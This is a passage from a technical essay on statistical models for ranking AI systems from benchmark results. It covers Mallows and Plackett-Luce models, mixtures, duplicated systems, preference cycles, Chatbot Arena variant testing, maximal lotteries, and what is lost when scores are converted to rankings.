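| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Across all groups of three to six metrics, the majorities formed a ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The conditions held less often for larger sets of models, so these percentages would probably be lower for a leaderboard with dozens of systems.

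A majority ranking can be consistent even when the individual rankings do not scatter around it. The 60/40 population is single-peaked along the line A to F, yet 40% of its users have exactly the opposite ranking from the majority. Under Gordienko and colleagues' conditions, a majority ordering exists, but the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models rest on a much stronger assumption about how the rankings vary.

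The four accuracy metrics also measure nearly the same thing, whether an answer matches the correct one, and differ only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allow. When two of them are combined with one efficiency metric, the two accuracy metrics usually agree and so determine the majority result. The 99.94% figure is therefore due in large part to counting one kind of evidence twice.

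### Related tasks counted as separate evidence

Double counting of evidence is harder to notice when it comes from tasks. In the earlier example, A won 12 of 20 tasks, which gave a probability of 0.81 that A was the better system. Suppose the benchmark contains each task four times with trivial changes, and both systems perform the same on every copy. A now wins 48 of 80, and the same calculation gives 0.96. The copies add no evidence, but the formula counts them as 60 new tasks.

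The same thing happens with full rankings. If an analyst enters every ranking four times, the Kemeny ranking, φ and the Plackett-Luce strengths stay the same, but every likelihood ratio is raised to the fourth power. In the five-task benchmark, the Mallows model made the data 2.7 times as probable under A B C D as under A C B D. With each task counted four times, the ratio becomes more than 50.

Real tasks are more often similar than identical. If tasks come in groups of c, and the results of two tasks in the same group have correlation ρ, then n tasks are worth about

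$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 80 tasks in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, this is 32. A win rate of 60% would then give a probability of about 0.87 that A is better.

Duplicating some tasks more than others can change the ordering as well as its certainty. In the five-task benchmark, C came first only in dialogue. If the benchmark had three dialogue tasks with that ranking instead of one, the Kemeny ranking would change from A B C D to A C B D. With five, it would be C A D B.

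#### Resampling whole groups

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related tasks instead of single tasks. In the example with 80 tasks, resampling single tasks puts A ahead about 96% of the time. Resampling the 20 groups puts A ahead 76% of the time and tied 12% of the time, the same percentages as without the copies.

Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis with subjects as units follows the same principle without resampling, by averaging all the answers within a subject and treating the average as one observation. Tests on such averages may also give safer rank sets than the bootstrap. In their simulations that included equally good systems, bootstrap rank sets contained the true positions only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for sets built from pairwise tests.

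The right groups depend on what the tasks have in common. Questions about the same passage belong together, as do different wordings of one question and votes by one person. Moondra and colleagues' data can't be grouped by voter because Arena does not identify voters, even though one person may have voted many times. Grouping also can't help when a single judge grades everything, since all the tasks then belong to one group. With only a few groups, resampling them estimates the uncertainty poorly, no matter how many tasks each contains.

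### Mixture models

An analyst can see a prompt's language or length, but other groups may be hidden. A mixture model estimates hidden groups from the rankings. With k groups, the probability of a ranking r is

$$P(r)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\alpha_c\,P_c(r),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the share of tasks in group c, and $P_c$ is a Mallows or Plackett-Luce model with its own parameters. A mixture still treats tasks as independent draws, but it no longer requires them to share one ordering.

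Analysts usually fit mixtures with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which repeats two steps. It calculates the probability that each ranking came from each group, then refits each group's model, weighting each ranking by that probability. Suppose two equally large Mallows groups have reference orderings A B C and B C A, both with φ = 0.5. The ranking A C B is at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second, so it came from the first group with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. The algorithm therefore gives it a weight of 0.8 when refitting the first group and 0.2 when refitting the second.

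Fitting a mixture estimates each group's size and ordering, and the probability that each task belongs to it. In the 51/49 example, a mixture could recover both orderings that a single model blurred together. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Plackett-Luce mixtures on rankings of language models' answers, including rankings by different criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Their method was on average 43.7% more accurate than simpler models at assigning rankings to the right groups, and 15.2% more accurate at predicting rankings.

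#### When rankings are too short

Even unlimited data may not reveal the groups if each ranking covers too few systems. Li and colleagues give an example in which half the rankings are A B C D and half are B A D C. If each judge ranks only three of the four systems, the results are the same as if half the rankings were A B D C and half were B A C D. In both cases judges are split on A and B and on C and D, and only rankings of all four systems can show whether the judges who put A above B also put C above D.

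Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that with 2k − 1 systems or fewer, different mixtures of k Plackett-Luce models, one for each group, can produce the same distribution of rankings. Telling two groups apart therefore takes at least four systems, and telling three apart takes at least six. They also show that with ten systems, up to 24 groups can be told apart, except at unusual parameter values. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), the top three places in each judge's ranking are enough to identify two groups.

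Benchmarks that run every system on every task usually meet these conditions, but anonymous paired votes do not. In simulations by Li and colleagues, mixture models fitted to paired comparisons did no better than random guessing at finding three or four groups.

#### When there are too few rankings

Groups are much easier to tell apart in theory than with a few dozen tasks. Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, gave the first algorithm that provably learns a Mallows mixture in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups. They also proved lower bounds on the data required, which limit how far any method can reduce the extra data needed for additional groups.

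*Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) shows that the number of rankings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, as it does for a single Mallows model. Noise is much more costly. For k equally large groups with φ close to 1, the number needed is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\phi}\right)^{2\lfloor \log_2 k\rfloor+2}.$$

Halving 1 − φ, for example from 0.1 to 0.05, therefore multiplies the number of rankings needed by 4 for one group, by 16 for two or three, and by 64 for four to seven.

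With too few rankings, a mixture can fit each one exactly. In the five-task benchmark, a mixture of five one-task groups, all with φ = 0, raises the log-likelihood from −11.8 for the single Mallows model to −8.0, but it gives probability zero to any ranking not among the five.

Fitting a mixture can also produce groups that do not exist, however large the dataset. Suppose all tasks follow the earlier Plackett-Luce model with strengths of 10, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, which a single Mallows model fits badly. A mixture of two Mallows models fits it almost perfectly, with reference orderings A B C and A C B and φ = 0.18. It gives each ordering a probability of 41%, compared with the true 42%. An analyst might conclude that B is better on half the tasks and C on the other half, although B and C are equally good on all of them. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model as well would expose the mistake, because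 it would fit the data with a single group.

A Plackett-Luce mixture with two groups and 15 systems has 29 free parameters, and MMLU's 57 subjects would provide only about two rankings per parameter. With so few tasks, it is usually safer to define the groups in advance, for example by subject or language, and check whether separate orderings predict the rankings on held-out tasks better than a common one.

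## What happens when systems are copied, added or beat each other in a cycle?

Leaderboards often list several versions of one language model, and these tend to fail on the same questions. The Plackett-Luce model cannot represent this overlap because it assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one system over another do not depend on which other systems are available.

Suppose A and B each win half the tasks. An evaluator adds B2, a copy of B that always ranks next to it, in random order. The rankings A B B2, A B2 B, B B2 A and B2 B A now each occur on a quarter of the tasks. Nothing about A or B has changed, but the conclusion about them depends on which part of the data the evaluator fits:

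| Model and data | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of B2 | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, full rankings | 0.281 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 56% |
| Plackett-Luce, first places only | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 33% |
| Bradley-Terry, after rank breaking | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% |

The full rankings count against A because Plackett-Luce splits each ranking into choices. Each win for A adds one choice in its favour, but each loss adds two against it, one to B and one to B's copy, and the model counts the second as new evidence. If all three systems were equally strong, A's expected number of wins in these choices would be 0.58 per task. It wins only 0.5, so the fit lowers A's strength. The effect grows with more copies, and with B and nine copies in the pool, the fitted chance that B beats A is 72%. Counting only first places favours A instead, because B and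 its copy split B's wins between them.

A new version of a model is rarely a perfect copy. If the pattern above holds on only half the tasks, and all six rankings are equally likely on the rest, the fit to full rankings gives B a 53% chance of beating A.

The Mallows model fails differently. Every possible reference ordering is equally far from the data on average, so the maximum likelihood estimate is φ = 1, which makes all rankings equally likely. This fit correctly favors neither A nor B, but it places A between the copies on a third of tasks, although A never ranks there in the data.

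These rankings match those in the earlier example, where the erratic system X came first on half the tasks and last on the other half. An analyst who sees only the rankings cannot tell whether A is erratic or its two rivals are copies of each other.

### Copies can reorder other systems

Rank breaking gave the right answer above because a Bradley-Terry model fits those pairs exactly. When no such model fits exactly, copies can distort the fit to pairs as well. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study this problem in reward models trained on human preferences. They build on an earlier result that, if every pair counts equally, the usual fit ranks items by average win rate, much as the Borda count does.

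Suppose B beats A 54% of the time, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. B's average win rate is 64.5% and A's is 63%, so B ranks first. If we add a copy of C, A's average rises to 68.7% and B's to only 68.0%, so A ranks first, although B still beats A 54% of the time. The copy gives more weight to results against C, which A beats more often than B does.

### Removing a system

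Removing the copy puts B back on top. If the Plackett-Luce model were exactly right, this could not happen, because removing systems from a Plackett-Luce ranking leaves a Plackett-Luce ranking of the rest with the same strengths. Removing a system would make the estimates less precise but would not bias them.

Mallows rankings lack this property even when the model is exactly right. With reference ordering A B C D and φ = 0.5, the model puts A above C with probability 76% and C above D with probability 67%. Removing B makes A and C neighbours in the reference ordering, as C and D already are. A Mallows model for the three remaining systems would have to give both pairs the same probability, so no such model fits. If A or D is removed instead, the other three still follow a Mallows model with the same φ. A leaderboard that follows a Mallows model can therefore drop its weakest systems and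 still follow one, but it can't drop those in the middle.

Leaderboards often remove systems. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 243 public models on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of them to voters, without announcing it. The site's official list of retired models had 47 names.

### Testing the axiom

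If every system has a score on every task, an evaluator can look for violations of Luce's axiom without new runs, by deleting one system from each ranking and recounting first places. In the copy example, the odds of A coming first rather than B are 2 to 1 with B2 in the pool and even without it. One hundred tasks would be enough to detect the violation. Since each pair of systems is evenly matched, under Plackett-Luce A would come first on about 33 tasks, and the actual 50 is 3.5 standard errors higher.

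A judge's opinion of two answers may change when a third is shown. Psychologists and marketing researchers have reported such effects in people. In one, called asymmetric dominance, an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added. To test for such effects, an evaluator has to collect new judgments with and without the third answer, because deleting systems from old rankings cannot reveal them.

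Both tests look for one particular violation. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, asked how much data a test needs if it must catch any violation of a given size. They measure the size δ as the total variation distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy the axiom, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. For a test that covers every possible subset of n systems, the number of choices must grow at least as fast as

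$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;2^{n/2}}{(\ln n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}.$$

Adding two systems to the pool roughly doubles this number, and halving δ quadruples it. The number grows quickly with the pool because the axiom can fail in a different way in each subset, and twenty systems have more than a million subsets of two or more.

The requirement is much milder when only some subsets matter. If the data consist only of pairs, the question is whether one set of strengths fits all of them, and the lower bound grows only in proportion to n/δ². These are minimums for the best possible test, and Seshadri and Ugander do not offer a test that reaches them. They also describe simulations by Cheng and Long in which existing tests often rejected data that satisfied the axiom, even in very large samples, and often accepted data that did not. An evaluator with a few dozen tasks therefore does better to test for a suspected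 problem, such as two versions of one model, than to test the axiom in general.

### Why neither model can represent a cycle

Suppose three systems take 100 tasks, and the ranking is C A B on 38 of them, A B C on 32 and B C A on 30. A beats B on 70 tasks, B beats C on 62, and C beats A on 68. To match these majorities, Plackett-Luce would have to assign A a higher strength than B, B a higher strength than C, and C a higher strength than A, which is impossible. The Mallows model gives the higher system in the reference ordering at least an even chance of beating the lower one, so its majorities can't form a cycle either.

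Both models still produce an answer. The Kemeny ranking is C, A, B, with φ at 0.75. The fitted Mallows model ranks C above B 62% of the time, but in the data B ranked above C on 62% of tasks.

Cycles also make the Kemeny ranking sensitive to copies. If C2 joins the pool and always ranks next to C, above or below it at random, the Kemeny ranking changes from C A B to B C C2 A (or the same with the copies swapped), so B moves from last place to first. The ordering C A B went against one majority, B over C. With the copy, keeping C on top means going against two majorities, and overruling the single majority for A over B produces less total disagreement with the rankings. A Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs keeps C first but moves B above A.

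*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a condition that also detects milder failures. Strengths can fit a set of win rates exactly only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every loop of systems. In the 100-task example, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.85, 0.49 and 0.75, which sum to 2.09. In the earlier example with win rates of 54%, 80% and 75%, the majorities form the consistent ranking B, A, C, but the sum around the loop is still 0.45. This mismatch allowed a copy of C to change the order of A and B.

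### How common are cycles?

Pooling verdicts from judges who are each consistent can produce a cycle, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes. A single judge can also contradict itself, and several groups have measured how often AI judges do.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare answers from four sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, regardless of how much the models differed in quality. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. For judgments of long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4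 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Most of these cycles do not appear in the overall ranking of systems. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models. But the win rates still did not fit a single scale, and comparing every system with one fixed baseline, as some benchmarks do, gave a different ranking when the baseline changed. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. This method requires comparing each new system with every other one instead of only the baseline. A variant compares it only with systems near its current rank, so the number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of systems.

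Xing analysed 15,001 decisive human votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, using only pairs with at least 100 such votes. The method splits the observed log-odds into a part that model strengths can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total variation in the log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, random noise would produce a share of 2.5% on average, and a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for coding prompts.

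The votes do not quite follow a Bradley-Terry model, but the departure is small. Allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of strengths loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The result does not show why the model fails. Xing's theory is that voters overlook differences that are hard to see, but different groups of users may instead want different things.

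*Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as measurement errors and filters them out before training on an AI judge's preferences, though it accepts that some are genuine. This is reasonable for single questions, where cycles mostly disappeared after averaging. But treating cycles as errors would not remove the excess cycles in the Arena votes, because those are what remain after allowing for random error.

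### Many variants of one model on a leaderboard

A developer can also gain from variants by submitting many and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let developers do this privately. In the first three months of 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

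In a test, the same 8-billion-parameter model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between the two entries. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, correctly replied that the confidence intervals of the identical entries overlapped. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so a 17-point gap means a win rate of 52%, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 15 points for the difference. But a developer can exploit this noise by hiding the lower score. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, the higher score of two identical entries is on average 6 points too high, and the highest of ten is on average 17 points too high.

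The two sides disagree most about the size of this effect. From their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports the order of magnitude of Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched systems, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

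Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up a developer picking a lucky variant with a developer picking one that voters really prefer, and that helping to find the second is "part of a benchmark's job". It also argues that the bias from luck disappears as new votes come in. The bias shrinks more slowly if the old votes stay in the fit, because an equal number of new votes then only halves it.

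Luck alone therefore probably does not add 50 or 100 points to a score with thousands of votes. But when four models are within 17 points of each other, a gain of 11 can still move a system up a few places. It also matters which developers test variants. Arena says that any developer may submit them, subject to capacity. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues want a limit of perhaps three variants at a time, and want every score published permanently. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first, shorter reply for ignoring the unpublished scores, which would also show the public how well a company's models are really doing.

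Variants that stay in the pool can also help a developer the way the copies of C helped A. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, broke down the ratings of 17 models by opponent. Each of the three top models gained most from comparisons with its own family, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro against the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that developers may choose which models to release partly by how well they compare with the developer's earlier or smaller models. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and may have favoured its own style.

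### Giving similar systems less weight

One remedy keeps the Bradley-Terry model but gives similar items less weight. Procaccia and colleagues weight each item by how different it is from the others, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the result. In the example where a copy of C put A ahead of B, giving C and its copy half weight each restores the original averages of 63% for A and 64.5% for B, so B ranks first again. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) proposes a similar fit in which repeated or closely related comparisons count for less and less.

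Someone has to define similarity, and the definition affects the ranking. Grouping models by company may not work, because models from different companies can give nearly identical answers and versions from one company can differ a great deal. Reducing the weight of repeated prompts also has a drawback. If many people ask for help with the same kind of email, a leaderboard that gives those requests less weight no longer measures average performance for its users.

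### Ratings from a game

Liu and colleagues treat evaluation as a three-player game instead of using averages. One player picks a prompt that separates the systems, and the other two each pick a system and try to win the comparison. The game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by being the only one to switch. A system's rating is how much a player's expected result would change if they switched from their equilibrium strategy to that system. Copying a prompt or a system gives the players no new options, so the ratings don't change.

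They tested this on 500 prompts by adding copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 additions, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500 additions.

Such a game can have many equilibria, and a method must choose among them in a way that copies do not affect. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by minimizing the largest possible gain from switching strategies, then the next largest, and so on. The resulting ratings are always unique, even though several equilibria may produce them.

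Equilibrium ratings can depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the best systems, so they are a poor measure of how a system does on typical requests. Nash averaging, an earlier method of this kind, did worst in the Mallows simulations by Lanctot and colleagues. The game also needs a judgment for every pair of systems on every prompt, which is a lot to collect for a large pool.

### Maximal lotteries

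When majorities form a cycle, any single winner loses to some other system. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) puts it, a method that picks one must break the cycle somewhere. A maximal lottery instead gives each system a probability, chosen so that a system drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any rival. Let the margin $M_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that i wins against j minus the share that it loses. The probabilities $p_i$ must then satisfy

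$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every system } j.$$

In the 100-task cycle, the margins are 0.40 for A over B, 0.24 for B over C and 0.36 for C over A. In a three-system cycle, each system's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 0.24 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.40 for C. If a copy of C is added, it and C share the 0.40, and A and B keep their probabilities. Adding the same copy moved B from last place to first in the Kemeny ranking.

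A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a system that beats every other, however small its lead. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how unstable this can be. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both rivals and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If 51% of users speak English, model 1 gets 100% of the probability. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%.

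Their robust lottery therefore chooses the probabilities that do best under the worst plausible mix of users. On Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top of the pooled votes. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back from the fit, it won more often among the worst-served language groups and slightly less often among the best-served ones. It also keeps the protection against copies, including those worse than the original.

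Unlike an ordinary maximal lottery, a robust lottery that is optimal for each of two populations may not be optimal for the two combined. The evaluator also has to choose the groups beforehand, and the lottery protects only those groups. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of lottery directly gives a leaderboard, although others have extended maximal lotteries to produce a ranking. The probabilities also don't measure strength, since a system with probability zero may be a close second or the worst in the pool. A company that can install only one model still has to choose among those that the lottery includes.

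## What is lost when benchmark scores are turned into rankings?

Most benchmarks produce scores, so an evaluator must convert them to rankings before fitting a Mallows or Plackett-Luce model. Suppose systems A, B and C score 90.1, 90.0 and 60.0 on one task and 90, 75 and 60 on another. Both tasks yield the ranking A B C. A's 0.1-point lead over B on the first task amounts to one question on a test of 1,000, but it counts the same in the ranking as A's 15-point lead on the second.

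Turning scores into rankings can reverse the conclusion about which system is better. If system A beats system B by 90.1 to 90.0 on two tasks and loses by 60 to 90 on a third, the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models both put A above B because A ranks higher on two of the three tasks, even though A's average score is 80.1 and B's is 90.0.

Rankings on many tasks preserve some information about margins, because a small average lead usually reverses on more tasks than a large one. Suppose A's lead over B is normally distributed across tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. A then ranks ahead on 51% of tasks if its average lead is 0.1 points, and on 99.9% if it is 15 points. But if A leads by exactly 0.1 points on every task, it ranks ahead on all of them, because rankings measure the consistency of a lead rather than its size.

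### Why evaluators accept the loss

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a method of combining results ordinal if it uses only which system beats which on each task, and cardinal if it also uses the size of the differences. Cardinal methods need scores that mean the same thing on every task, which *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) considers a strong assumption for benchmarks. For example, a point of accuracy on a multiple-choice test has no obvious equivalent in BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation.

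Even on a common scale, the choice of average can change which system ranks higher. If A scores 90 and 40 on two tasks and B scores 64 on both, A has the higher arithmetic mean (65 to 64) and B has the higher geometric mean (64 to 60). An ordinal method avoids this choice, but here it shows only that each system won one task.

Rankings also limit the influence of any single task. A system that beats its rivals by a huge margin on one task ranks no higher there than if it had beaten them narrowly. This probably helped the ranking methods on the Atari games, where simple averaging did so badly. It also limits what a developer can gain by training a system on one task's test data.

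Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, say that rankings often carry over to new test sets better than scores do. They cite Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for image classifiers and found that accuracies shifted while the order stayed stable. Errors in an answer key can also shift scores without changing the order. If a tenth of the answers in the key to a four-option test are random, true accuracies of 90%, 75% and 60% become 83.5%, 70% and 56.5% on average.

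Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate from the rankings can be better than the best possible estimate from the original scores. They argue that scores are often poorly calibrated, so in practice an analyst may do better without them. That is a reason to distrust particular scores, but it is a weak argument for rankings when every task reports the same well-understood measure.

Missing results are a stronger reason to use rankings instead of average scores. Suppose system A scores 90 on an easy task and 50 on a hard one, while system B is tested only on the hard task and scores 55. A's average is 70 and B's is 55, although B did better on the only task they share. A ranking model compares the two directly only on that shared task. It can still mislead if developers publish results only for tasks that suit their systems.

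When every pair has been compared, a model may add little to counting wins. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment by Liusie and colleagues in which win rates and the Bradley-Terry model performed almost identically in that case, while Bradley-Terry did slightly but consistently better when some pairs were missing. *Beyond Arrow* lists earlier proposals for combining benchmark rankings, including one that uses the Kemeny ranking and one that adapts the Borda count to missing scores.

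### Right-or-wrong questions

Converting scores to rankings also creates ties, most often when each question counts as a separate task. If answers can only be right or wrong, a question divides the systems into those that answered correctly and those that did not, with no order within either group. A question that every system solves, or that none does, provides no information about their order.

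The Plackett-Luce model can handle such data exactly if the analyst treats the order within each group as unknown. The probability of the observed split is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that fit it. If ten of 20 systems succeed, their possible orders alone number 3.6 million. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, replace the sum with a single integral. If U is the group that succeeded and $W_V$ is the total strength of the group that failed, the probability is

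$$\int_0^1 \prod_{i\in U}\left(1-u^{\,w_i/W_V}\right)du.$$

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the probability that A and B succeed and C fails is 0.610, the sum of 0.381 for the ranking A B C and 0.229 for B A C.

Hariri and colleagues use a simpler method. For each pair of systems, they count how often one was right where the other was wrong. They state that the Plackett-Luce likelihood "collapses" to a function of these counts when answers are right or wrong, and they fit the model to the counts, which makes it the same as Bradley-Terry. The collapse comes from their fitting method, because the exact likelihood depends on more than the counts. For example, if systems A, B and C each solve one question that the other two fail, the six pairwise wins are the same as if each fails one question that the other two solve. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the exact probability is 0.023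 in the first case and 0.018 in the second.

The choice can change the ordering. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with eight questions:

| Number of questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| **Total right** | **6** | **5** | **2** |

A has the highest accuracy and beats B by three questions to two. The fit to pairwise wins nevertheless puts B first, while the exact likelihood agrees with accuracy:

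| Method | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to pairwise wins | 0.444 | 0.457 | 0.099 |
| Exact Plackett-Luce likelihood | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.130 |

B comes out ahead in the first fit because B never failed a question that C solved, while A failed two that C solved. The gaps at the top are tiny, but repeating the eight questions a million times in the same proportions would not change the estimates or the order. Hariri and colleagues checked every possible set of up to seven questions for three systems and found none in which accuracy and the fit to pairwise wins give opposite strict orders.

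The Kemeny ranking, the ordering that contradicts the fewest pairwise wins, cannot disagree with accuracy in this way. When systems A and B answer the same questions once each, the questions that both solve cancel out, so A's wins over B minus B's wins over A equal the difference in their numbers of right answers. The more accurate system therefore always wins more questions than it loses against the other, and majorities can't form a cycle. This makes the Kemeny ranking the same as the order of accuracy.

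Counting pairwise wins also gives some questions more weight than others. With 20 systems, a question that ten of them solve produces 100 wins, and a question that only one solves produces 19. Like rank breaking, counting wins this way makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Seventy-two methods on the same answers

Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on four mathematics benchmarks, each with only 30 problems and 80 trials per problem. On each benchmark, the ranking by average accuracy had a mean Kendall correlation of between 0.93 and 0.95 with the rankings from the other 71 methods. With 20 systems, a correlation of 0.94 means that two rankings put about six of the 190 pairs in the opposite order.

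Plackett-Luce, fitted to pairwise wins, gave exactly the same order as accuracy on only one of the four benchmarks. The table gives each ordering's mean correlation with the orderings from all the other methods.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Plackett-Luce | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.941 | 0.940 | no |
| AIME 2025 | 0.934 | 0.916 | no |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.950 | 0.950 | yes |
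| BrUMO 2025 | 0.954 | 0.938 | no |

The differences are small, and the correlation between the Plackett-Luce order and the accuracy order never fell below 0.85. Bradley-Terry had the same figures as Plackett-Luce in every case, as expected when both use the same counts.

The number of trials mattered much more than the choice among good methods. With one trial per question, the best method on each benchmark had a mean correlation of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the order from 80 trials. A correlation of 0.79 corresponds to about 20 pairs of systems in reversed order. Pooling all 120 problems raised the best correlation to 0.865, which 21 methods shared. These included average accuracy and several voting rules that necessarily rank systems by accuracy when each system answers once. Plackett-Luce had a lower correlation, between 0.81 and 0.86.

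A ranking method can also be stable without agreeing with accuracy. On the pooled problems, one version of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes the systems with below-average Borda counts, came closest to its own 80-trial ordering (0.89), but its correlation with the order of accuracy was only 0.81.

All these comparisons use the same 30 problems per benchmark, whether each model is run once or 80 times. Averaging over 80 trials removes most of the run-to-run noise but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. A different set of 30 might have put the models in a different order, no matter how many times each model answered them.

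### ONEBench

ONEBench, built by Ghosh and colleagues, applies Plackett-Luce to much larger and less uniform collections. It converts the results on each question, whatever the metric, into a ranking of the systems that answered it, then combines these rankings. The researchers tested it on two leaderboards for language models and two for models that also process images (VHELM and LMMs-Eval). The table gives the Kendall correlation between each method's ordering and the ordering by mean score.

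| Leaderboard | Systems | Plackett-Luce | Bradley-Terry | Elo | Borda | Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 79 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VHELM | 25 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| LMMs-Eval | 14 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The Dowdall system gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Elo, as used here, updates the ratings after each comparison, so its result depends on the order of the comparisons.

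Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Plackett-Luce fits real data well and outperforms the alternatives. But their Plackett-Luce method, like the Bradley-Terry method, breaks the rankings into pairs, and for pairs the two models have the same formula. Plackett-Luce's lead over Bradley-Terry must therefore come from something other than the choice model, perhaps which pairs each method uses or how it handles ties.

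Using mean scores as the standard is a larger problem. A high correlation with them shows that a method gives results similar to averaging, but it doesn't show that the model describes how systems' results vary. Ghosh and colleagues call the mean a suboptimal standard and hope to replace it, but they say no other standard is available for real data. If the mean is flawed, a method that corrects its flaws should rank systems differently than the mean does.

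The correlation of 0.99 in the table for the Open LLM Leaderboard is expected, because every dataset there marks answers right or wrong, and pairwise majorities must then follow accuracy if every system answers every question. LMMs-Eval mixes right-or-wrong marks with text-overlap measures and grades from an AI judge. Converting these scores to rankings discards more information, and the correlation falls to 0.64, which means that about 16 of 91 pairs are in the opposite order. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the ranking or the mean is more useful.

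Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement too. ONEBench counts questions, so an LMMs-Eval dataset with 43,000 questions can outweigh one with 60 by about 700 to 1. A mean that gives each dataset equal weight would produce a different order even if no information were lost in converting scores to rankings.

#### Removing 95% of the data

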